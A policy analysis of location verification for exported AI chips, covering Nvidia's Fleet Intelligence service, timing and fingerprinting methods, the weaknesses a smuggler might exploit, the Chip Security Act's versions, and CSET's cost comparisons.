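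The penalty matters most, because the operator controls the server and can uninstall the agent. Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to an operator whose servers disappear from the service. Like BIS's threat of future export restrictions, that would deter a front company less than a neocloud that plans to expand.

The requirement's scope also depends on which companies count as neoclouds outside the United States. Chinese-owned RiCloud may not count, because it is based in California. A buyer that claims to want the chips for its own use, as Company-1 did, may not count either.

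Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had not acknowledged smuggling to China before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards.

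His admission removes the argument that tracking would find nothing, but it leaves open whether Nvidia should do the tracking. The hearing gave an example of the conflict of interest that CSET hopes to avoid by having an independent body run landmark servers. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), senators ask about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed and Huang's undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. Nvidia plans to appoint a chief compliance officer who will report to the board as well as to Huang. This helps, but the officer would still work for the company that makes the sales.

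### What a copied key would do

A timing check locates whatever signed the reply, so a copied key can make it locate the wrong machine.

Suppose a smuggler copies a Blackwell chip's key to an ordinary computer, leaves the computer with an intermediary in Singapore, and moves the chip from Singapore to Shanghai. When the landmark server sends a challenge, the computer signs it and replies within 2 milliseconds. The reply time correctly shows that the signer is within 200 kilometres of the server, but because the signature matches the chip's certificate, the check wrongly places the chip there too.

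The computer could hold thousands of keys and respond on behalf of a whole data centre. Nvidia could revoke a copied key's certificate, but it would first have to discover the copy. Responses from two different places using the same key would reveal the copy, but the smuggler can avoid this by preventing the chip in Shanghai from responding.

Researchers have shown that people with specialised laboratory equipment and physical access to a chip can sometimes recover the secrets stored inside it. Tee and Happel add that Nvidia did not design its confidential-computing features, including the attestation keys, to withstand advanced physical attacks.

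Smugglers would copy keys only if it were profitable. Company-1's servers cost about $31,000 per chip, and some buyers in China have paid one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a smuggler may have roughly $16,000 to $31,000 per chip to cover expenses and profit. The chip also has to work after its key is copied, or it can't be sold. Few smugglers will bother if each chip needs weeks in a laboratory. But if someone finds a cheap method that works on every chip of a generation, attestation alone will no longer prove where any of those chips are.

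### Recognising a chip by its manufacturing flaws

Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying a chip by a physical trait instead of a stored key. No two chips are made exactly alike, and the slight differences affect how quickly their parts work.

The test identifies an AI chip by the order in which its many processing units, which work in parallel, update a shared counter. A program makes each unit add one to the counter and record the number it found there, which shows the unit's place in the order. This order tends to differ from chip to chip. The program repeats the test many times and joins the results into one long list of numbers, which is the chip's fingerprint.

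An attacker could easily record a single fixed fingerprint and replay it, so the program starts from a random number, called a seed. The seed determines how long each unit waits before joining the race and which of its threads (parallel streams of instructions) takes part. A new seed gives a new fingerprint. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many secret seeds. A landmark server would later send one of these seeds, time the reply and compare the fingerprint in it with the recorded one.

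To compare two fingerprints *a* and *b*, Tee and Happel add up the differences between their entries:

*D*(*a*, *b*) = Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|

The smaller *D* is, the more likely both came from the same chip. Tee and Happel rented 24 of Nvidia's H200 chips and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They treated eight of every ten runs as the manufacturer's recordings and used the other two as tests. The closest recording came from the right chip in 98.8 percent of tests. When they ran each test twice and kept the better match, they identified every chip correctly. In a separate test of eight chips with 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

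These are good results for a first attempt, and they come from a chip that Fleet Intelligence cannot attest. But identifying one chip among 24 is much easier than among 100,000, and Tee and Happel expect that a larger fleet would need more fingerprints per chip. Even with two runs per test, their confidence interval allows for an error rate of 1.5 percent. At that rate, one round of checks on 100,000 chips would produce 1,500 mistakes, though repeating the test would probably correct many of them.

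Nobody yet knows whether a fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages, heats up, restarts or travels. If shipping alone changed it, honest buyers would fail their first check. Researchers also have not ruled out that a smuggler could predict the answers. A smuggler who owned the chip for a month could run the program on millions of seeds and try to build a model that imitates the chip. Tee and Happel recommend repeated attempts to break the method and suggest developing several different tests, so that a smuggler who defeats one could still be caught by another.

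The test is also slow, taking about 2.9 seconds per run. Forwarding a challenge from Singapore to Shanghai and back adds as little as 38 milliseconds, or about 1.3 percent, so a smuggler could hide the entire detour by making the program run that much faster. Tee and Happel recognise this problem and mention that an adversary might gain time by overclocking the chip, or running it above its rated speed. Timing the chip's signature and using the fingerprint only for identity would not help, because a smuggler with a copied key and a relay could defeat the two tests separately. The fingerprint needs to be much faster, or its running time very predictable, before it can resist an intermediary.

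The recordings also take time, because each seed is good for only one check. A chip that answers daily for five years would need about 1,800 seeds, and recording them at eight runs each would occupy the chip for nearly 12 hours before sale. Weekly checks would cut this to less than two hours, which a manufacturer might accept more readily.

### Protecting the key instead

Tamper-resistant hardware stores the key and makes it harder to copy. Banks already use it to protect the keys used in card payments. If sensors around the device detect an attempt to open it, the device erases the key before anyone can read it. An AI server could have an enclosure with similar sensors, or stronger protection could be built into the chip itself.

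Tamper-resistant hardware is the stronger option if it works. Opening the enclosure would leave the chip unable to sign, and the missing replies would alert the regulator. Signing with the key also still takes only milliseconds, which keeps the distance limit tight. Fingerprinting doesn't depend on a stored secret, but its security is unproven, and at 2.9 seconds a run it is still too slow to support a useful distance limit.

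Fingerprinting could be introduced fastest. Because it is software, a manufacturer could start recording chips' fingerprints as soon as the method was reliable enough. Inspectors could also record chips that customers already own, if they supervised the process. Better protection inside a chip requires a new design, which usually takes years. A server enclosure could arrive sooner than that, but fitting one to servers already in use would require visiting every data centre and would not help if someone had already copied the key.

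At Company-1's prices, a server with eight chips costs about $250,000, so a $2,500 enclosure would add 1 percent to the price. Maintenance could cost more than the enclosure. Technicians open servers to replace failed parts, and a tamper sensor set off by a repair would erase an honest owner's keys. Someone trusted would have to install new keys, which would take the server out of service and give a dishonest technician an opportunity to cheat.

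For chips already in use, fingerprints are probably most useful during inspections. An inspector at the server can make sure it isn't forwarding the test elsewhere, so the 2.9 seconds don't matter. For future chips, a well-protected key looks like the better basis for remote checks.

### Surveillance, backdoors and lost sales

Fleet Intelligence collects far more data than a location check needs. It records how busy each chip is, which can show when a customer is training a model and roughly how large the job is. Neoclouds and their customers may not want Nvidia to know this, especially if they also buy chips from its rivals. Seyfferth (2026), in *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten*, treats the data collection as something a neocloud's customers should clarify.

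In December 2025 Nvidia described the service as optional, customer-installed and unable to change a chip's settings. It has published the agent's source code, so customers can see what the agent collects. These are good answers to the fear of hidden spying, but the service will no longer be optional for the neoclouds that Nvidia's requirement covers. A version that sent only what the location check needs (the signed reply, its timing and the chip's identity) would be a better answer.

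Some critics worry more about control than about privacy. In August 2025 Nvidia argued that exported chips should not have backdoors or kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely, because hackers could find and use them. "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor," the company said, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). This argument is persuasive against a kill switch but much weaker against a chip that signs a random number, because Nvidia's newer chips already do that and the signed reply gives nobody control over them. After announcing Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia told CNBC that "There is no kill switch", according to a report republished by Vietnam Star.

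Like any program that runs on thousands of valuable servers, the agent carries some risk. Administrators need full system privileges to install it. One early update closed off outside access to part of the software and added security checks. Open code and prompt fixes reduce the risk but don't remove it. An operator could reduce it further by isolating the agent from customers' data.

China has pressed Nvidia over the same fear. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features on exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 in the following weeks. They also wanted those companies to use Chinese chips,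 so it is hard to tell how much security concerns motivated them.

Denials from Nvidia are unlikely to satisfy a government that suspects it of working with Washington. An outside test would be more convincing, and a narrow location check is easier to test than a large monitoring program. Even if the service passes, some buyers will dislike its purpose. A customer in the Gulf or Southeast Asia with nothing to hide may still object to reporting to an American company that answers to American regulators. Nvidia could lose the sale if a competitor offers comparable chips without this requirement.

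So far the sellers have complained mostly about delay. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new licensing rules put honest customers who had already passed background checks through "an entirely new layer of compliance". His company will adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helps customers get approval. The tool would then benefit lawful buyers, but only if BIS accepts its reports as evidence.

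## The Chip Security Act and the cost of checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make the Commerce Department decide what evidence of a chip's location it accepts and then require that evidence for advanced AI chips sold abroad. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, argued in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting such chips needs to be confident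 that the Chinese military won't get them.

### What the bill requires

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced AI chip that a company exports, sends on from one foreign country to another, or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism need not be part of the chip. On-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers could all count, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which estimates the cost of the committee's version of the bill.

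In June 2026 Huizenga offered a slightly different version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) describes these mechanisms in more detail:

- Someone periodically audits or counts the chips at the buyer's approved site.
- A company periodically confirms that all the chips are accounted for. It must have its headquarters in the United States, be a subsidiary of such a company, or have Commerce's approval as reliable. An American company that signs for its chips must also keep secure control of them, from operation and repair through to disposal. The bill calls these statements attestations, but they come from a company and have nothing to do with a chip's signature.
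- Trusted landmark servers run ping-based location checks.

The June version leaves out chips inside the United States and products that nobody designed or marketed for AI data centres.

The *Chip Security Act* as Huizenga first introduced it (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) required location checks and had shorter deadlines than the committee's version. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the two. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the main clauses in full.

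| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What they must do | Verify a chip's location | Show reliably whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" | Same as March, in line with Commerce's own recommendations |
| When someone must report | On credible information of a wrong place, a wrong user or tampering | When a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern | Commerce may impose the March duty |
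| Review of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Adopting stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional | Optional |

The change in the reporting duty matters because, under the 2025 text, a seller that never looked for its chips would have had no credible information to report. The committee's version requires a report when a check fails to clear a chip, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. BIS would therefore learn of a chip that stopped responding, even if nobody knew where it was. The June version weakens this by making the duty optional.

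In another respect the original duty was broader, because it covered any move away from the licensed location and any diversion to a different user. It would have applied if a Singaporean buyer handed its chips to a Chinese client without moving them. The later versions cover only chips that go to a destination of concern. The 2025 text also required Commerce to study ways of verifying what work a chip is doing, but the June version no longer mentions such methods.

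If the bill became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027, and stronger ones might not be required until about the end of 2030. Rehman considers this far too slow and wants Commerce to act well before the deadlines. Under the June version, Commerce would have 210 days to report on which mechanisms are feasible and cost-effective, and 270 days to propose regulations.

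### Kill switches and new hardware

*The Chip Security Act*, published by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, slightly overstates the bill's protections when it says the bill explicitly forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware. Under the relevant clause, nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing (here, making a chip stop working outside a permitted area). In the June version, the clause also covers mechanisms that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity. But the bill doesn't stop a chipmaker from adding a kill switch voluntarily, and the June version leaves Commerce's enforcement powers under other laws intact.

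Under the clause, a chip smuggled to Shanghai would keep running at full speed after failing its timing test, and somebody would have to investigate.

The June version also doesn't direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to a chip. Software updates could meet the requirement, so it could realistically cover chips already on sale. Better protection for the secret key inside a chip would probably depend on the chipmakers, or on Commerce's later review of stronger mechanisms.

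### The defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act almost every year, so lawmakers often attach other bills to it. Huizenga drafted one such attachment, which appears in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the new defence bill.

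By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate versions of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). American Compass, a conservative think tank, published a letter to House leaders supporting three chip provisions that were reportedly already in a package of Senate amendments. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of bills restricting chip sales to China. The set presumably included the Chip Security Act, which was one of three chip bills under consideration. Politico called this a significant endorsement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Act was still a proposal in early December, as the final text of the defence bill was due later that month.

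### Which mechanism a dishonest buyer would choose

A buyer planning to send its chips to China would prefer the company statement, because nobody has to visit the site or contact the chips, but it would have trouble qualifying. A firm like Company-1, the Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case, could not sign for itself unless Commerce had approved it as reliable. Super Micro could not honestly sign either, since it no longer controlled the servers after selling them. The option seems reasonable for an American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Malaysia.

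Chinese-owned companies in the United States are a harder case. RiCloud's office is in San Jose but its parent is in Shenzhen, so Commerce would need to decide whether RiCloud counts as headquartered in the United States. Export rules already take into account a company's ultimate parent, and using the same test here would close a gap.

Most smugglers would therefore have to settle for audits. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a buyer could have time to prepare, as Company-1 allegedly did with its dummy servers. Commerce could write stricter rules, but if audits were annual, a buyer could ship the chips after one audit and go undetected for up to a year.

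A smuggler would most want to avoid timing tests. They can run every day, and under the committee's version, a chip that doesn't respond must eventually prompt a report. To pass, the smuggler would need to copy the chip's key or corrupt a landmark server, either of which is much harder than moving a label.

By contrast, an intermediary that keeps its chips in Singapore and rents them to a Chinese company could pass an audit honestly, but it might well choose timing tests because they are cheap and give it a clean record to show investigators. None of the three mechanisms would expose its client.

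Under the bill, Commerce chooses how a chip's location must be verified, and the June version lets it set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could accept statements from established American cloud companies and require timing tests for unfamiliar buyers in places where smuggling is common. If Commerce let every buyer choose, the strictest option would mostly be used by buyers who weren't smuggling chips.

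### Whether chipmakers can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia took a different view in private. He told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. Foster wants the bill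 to pass, and nobody else has described the conversations publicly.

His account is still plausible. Nvidia's newer chips already sign messages, and its monitoring service already reports where servers are. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) supports the bill by citing a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100s, so the basic method can no longer be called "untested". But the demonstration doesn't show how often chips would wrongly fail the location check if a million of them were in ordinary data centres. The industry's stronger argument is about reliability at that scale, and Foster's conversations don't seem to have settled it.

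Tech Policy Press objects more broadly that real-time tracking would need vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. This would be a serious problem for continuous tracking of every chip. The bill requires less, because one reply a day to a landmark server from the right area would probably be enough to show that a chip had not gone to China.

Chips could also check on one another. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly check that their neighbours are still present. These checks show which machines are together but not where they are, so a thief would have to move the whole group to avoid notice. That would help against someone who removes a few servers from a working data centre, but would do little against a buyer like Company-1, which could send a complete cluster to China.

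### How CSET compared the methods

The fullest study of the costs is the report that Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published at CSET in September 2026. They assessed five categories of method:

- physical inspections, in which someone visits the chips
- mail-in inspections, in which the owner returns particular chips
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, network maps and ping-based checks.

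Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four of CSET's criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also hard to verify or inaccurate. Voltgrid News reports that, according to CSET, ping-based checks can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best.

The researchers compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to find. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks.

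This result is strong because it doesn't depend on one set of guesses about costs or smuggling. But all the scenarios come from the same model, so running 10 million of them cannot correct a mistake in how it represents smugglers. The comparison is also per dollar, so a large enough inspection programme might still find chips that timing tests miss, such as those whose keys a smuggler has copied, but it would be an expensive way to search for the rest.

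CSET concludes that location verification would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but warns that the methods' significant shortcomings have received too little attention. It wants physical inspections to continue, to follow up leads.

### A rough price per chip

The simple calculation below shows why inspections struggle to compete and how the cost compares with the price of a chip. Its inputs are assumptions, except for staff costs, which use the Congressional Budget Office's figure of $240,000 a year for each additional BIS employee.

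Suppose a million American AI chips are in foreign data centres, at 500 sites with 2,000 chips each. If each inspector visits 40 sites a year, their pay comes to $6,000 a visit. Travel adds $5,000, bringing the cost to $11,000 a visit, or $5.5 million to visit every site once a year.

Suppose a timing system needs 100 landmark servers at $10,000 a year each and 20 people to run it and sort through its alarms. It would cost $5.8 million a year, about the same as annual inspections. But an inspector would see each site on only one day a year, while the servers could test every chip daily. Monthly inspections would cost $66 million a year.

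The gap also widens if the chips are more spread out. If the same million chips were at 5,000 sites with 200 each, visiting every site once a year would cost $55 million. The timing system would need more help with connections and probably some more landmarks, but far less than ten times the budget. This fits CSET's view that ping-based checks become relatively cheaper as the number of chips grows.

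Even a useful timing system would need inspections to follow up suspicious results. Adding 200 visits a year brings the annual total to $8 million, or $8 per chip. Over five years of use, each chip would cost $40 to check.

AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. *The AI economy could crash on mounting chip costs* (Kumar, 2026) compares the price of one Blackwell chip to that of a new Tesla Model 3. Company-1 paid about $31,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. At that price, checking would add $40, or about 0.13 percent. If the assumptions are too low by a factor of ten, it would add $400, or 1.3 percent. The whole system would cost as much per year as about 260 of the roughly 80,000 chips Company-1 bought.

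These figures leave out the owner's own work, which would cost small buyers the most per chip. A data centre with 2,000 chips might spend $10,000 a year on firewall changes and unanswered tests, or $5 a chip. A university with eight chips that spent $2,000 a year would pay $250 a chip, or $1,250 over five years, which is 4 percent of the chip's price. Small owners would need much simpler procedures, perhaps with the server's seller handling routine faults.

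### Why the estimate from 2024 was so low

In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-only timing scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer repeated the figure as the possible cost of rolling out the necessary firmware update. IAPS made its estimate before anyone had tried to use such a scheme in export enforcement, and it is too low for the system Congress is now considering.

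The software may still be cheap, since a few dozen rented servers and a small update to code that already signs messages could plausibly fit within a million dollars. But that sum would pay for one of the Congressional Budget Office's hypothetical employees for only about four years. That person would have to track every resale, answer operators in many countries and investigate chips that stopped responding. CSET's recommended system includes an independent operator, one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, and physical inspections. So the estimates probably differ mostly in how much of the work they include, not in the price of sending pings.

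### Who would pay

The bill sets no fee for checking chips. Exporters would have to provide the location-checking mechanisms, so chip designers and server makers would probably pay at first and pass the cost on to buyers. Checks would also take up data-centre operators' staff time, and any audits Commerce required would disrupt their operations.

The Congressional Budget Office expects the government's share of the cost to be small. It estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, for a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Congress would still have to provide the money in its annual spending bills.

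The budget office also concludes that the bill would cost private companies less than $214 million a year, counting only those that don't need an export licence but would have to give Commerce information about chips. That figure is a legal threshold, not an estimate of the bill's total cost to the industry. The office does not count the cost of the security mechanisms, because it treats new conditions on an export licence as part of a permission that companies were never guaranteed.

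Under the June version, Commerce would recommend where it could loosen export rules for chips with security mechanisms. Looser rules could be worth much more to buyers than the checks cost. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, getting its licence one day sooner brings in $48, enough to cover a rough estimate of the cost of checking it for five years.

The June version also lets Commerce waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness. Commerce would have to show that it couldn't solve the problem with its other powers, and give Congress a detailed analysis at least 30 days beforehand. The waiver offers some protection if foreign customers switch to chips without tracking, but it also gives the industry a reason to keep arguing that they will.

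### Who should run the system

CSET suggests that BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties could keep track of where each chip should be and report when it isn't there, though each option has an obvious weakness.

BIS already receives licence applications and can punish violations, so it would need the fewest new powers. But it is short of staff, and foreign data centres may be reluctant to connect their servers to a system run by an American enforcement agency. Chip designers know their products best and could probably start soonest, but they earn money from the customers they would have to report. If Nvidia and AMD ran separate systems, they would also need two sets of landmark servers when one might be enough.

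An independent organisation could serve all the designers and would have less reason to overlook violations by a large customer. CSET recommends that such an organisation run both the landmark servers and the servers that collect the results. It would have the locations of most of the world's advanced AI chips, which would make it an attractive target for spies, so it should keep only the data it needs, such as each chip's identity, permitted area and latest result. It would also need income that didn't depend on pleasing chip companies. One option is a fixed charge on each exported chip, and on the assumptions above, $40 would be enough.

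Whoever runs the system needs an up-to-date record of chips and their permitted locations. The bill allows the Commerce Department to keep such a record, including each chip's current user, but doesn't require it. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory, and CSET's proposal would hardly work without one.

The system would also have to comply with local laws, and some countries restrict sending data abroad or have strict privacy rules. The June version directs Commerce to work out how its requirements would apply in those countries. A landmark server inside such a country could measure the chips' response times and send out only whether each chip had passed, which would reveal less than sending its coordinates.

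### More leads than investigators

BIS already struggles to follow up on the evidence it has. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, describes federal cases involving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips and contrasts that sum with BIS's much smaller budget. Daily tests of a million chips would give BIS many more leads to investigate.

Suppose 1 percent of the million chips, or 10,000, fail to respond in a given week. Even if the owners quickly explained 99 percent of these failures, 100 would remain. If each took an employee two days to investigate, the ten additional employees in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate could investigate 25 a week, working on nothing else. The office also expects them to write regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress.

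The operator could reduce the load by grouping missing chips by owner. Its own staff could also handle the first questions, as in the rough budget above, and send BIS only the cases they couldn't resolve.

BIS could also act without completing an investigation. If an owner had many missing chips and didn't explain them by the deadline, BIS could hold its next shipments until it did. This would take little staff time, but a front company that already had all the chips it wanted could ignore the hold, so BIS would still need investigators for the most damaging cases. An honest data centre could also lose weeks of business because a badly configured firewall made its chips appear missing, so BIS would need someone to answer appeals promptly.

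More alarms also may not lead to many more penalties. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to result in more licence refusals, but very few additional people and companies to face civil or criminal penalties. If that is right, most of the bill's effect would come from BIS refusing to license new chip exports to suspicious buyers.
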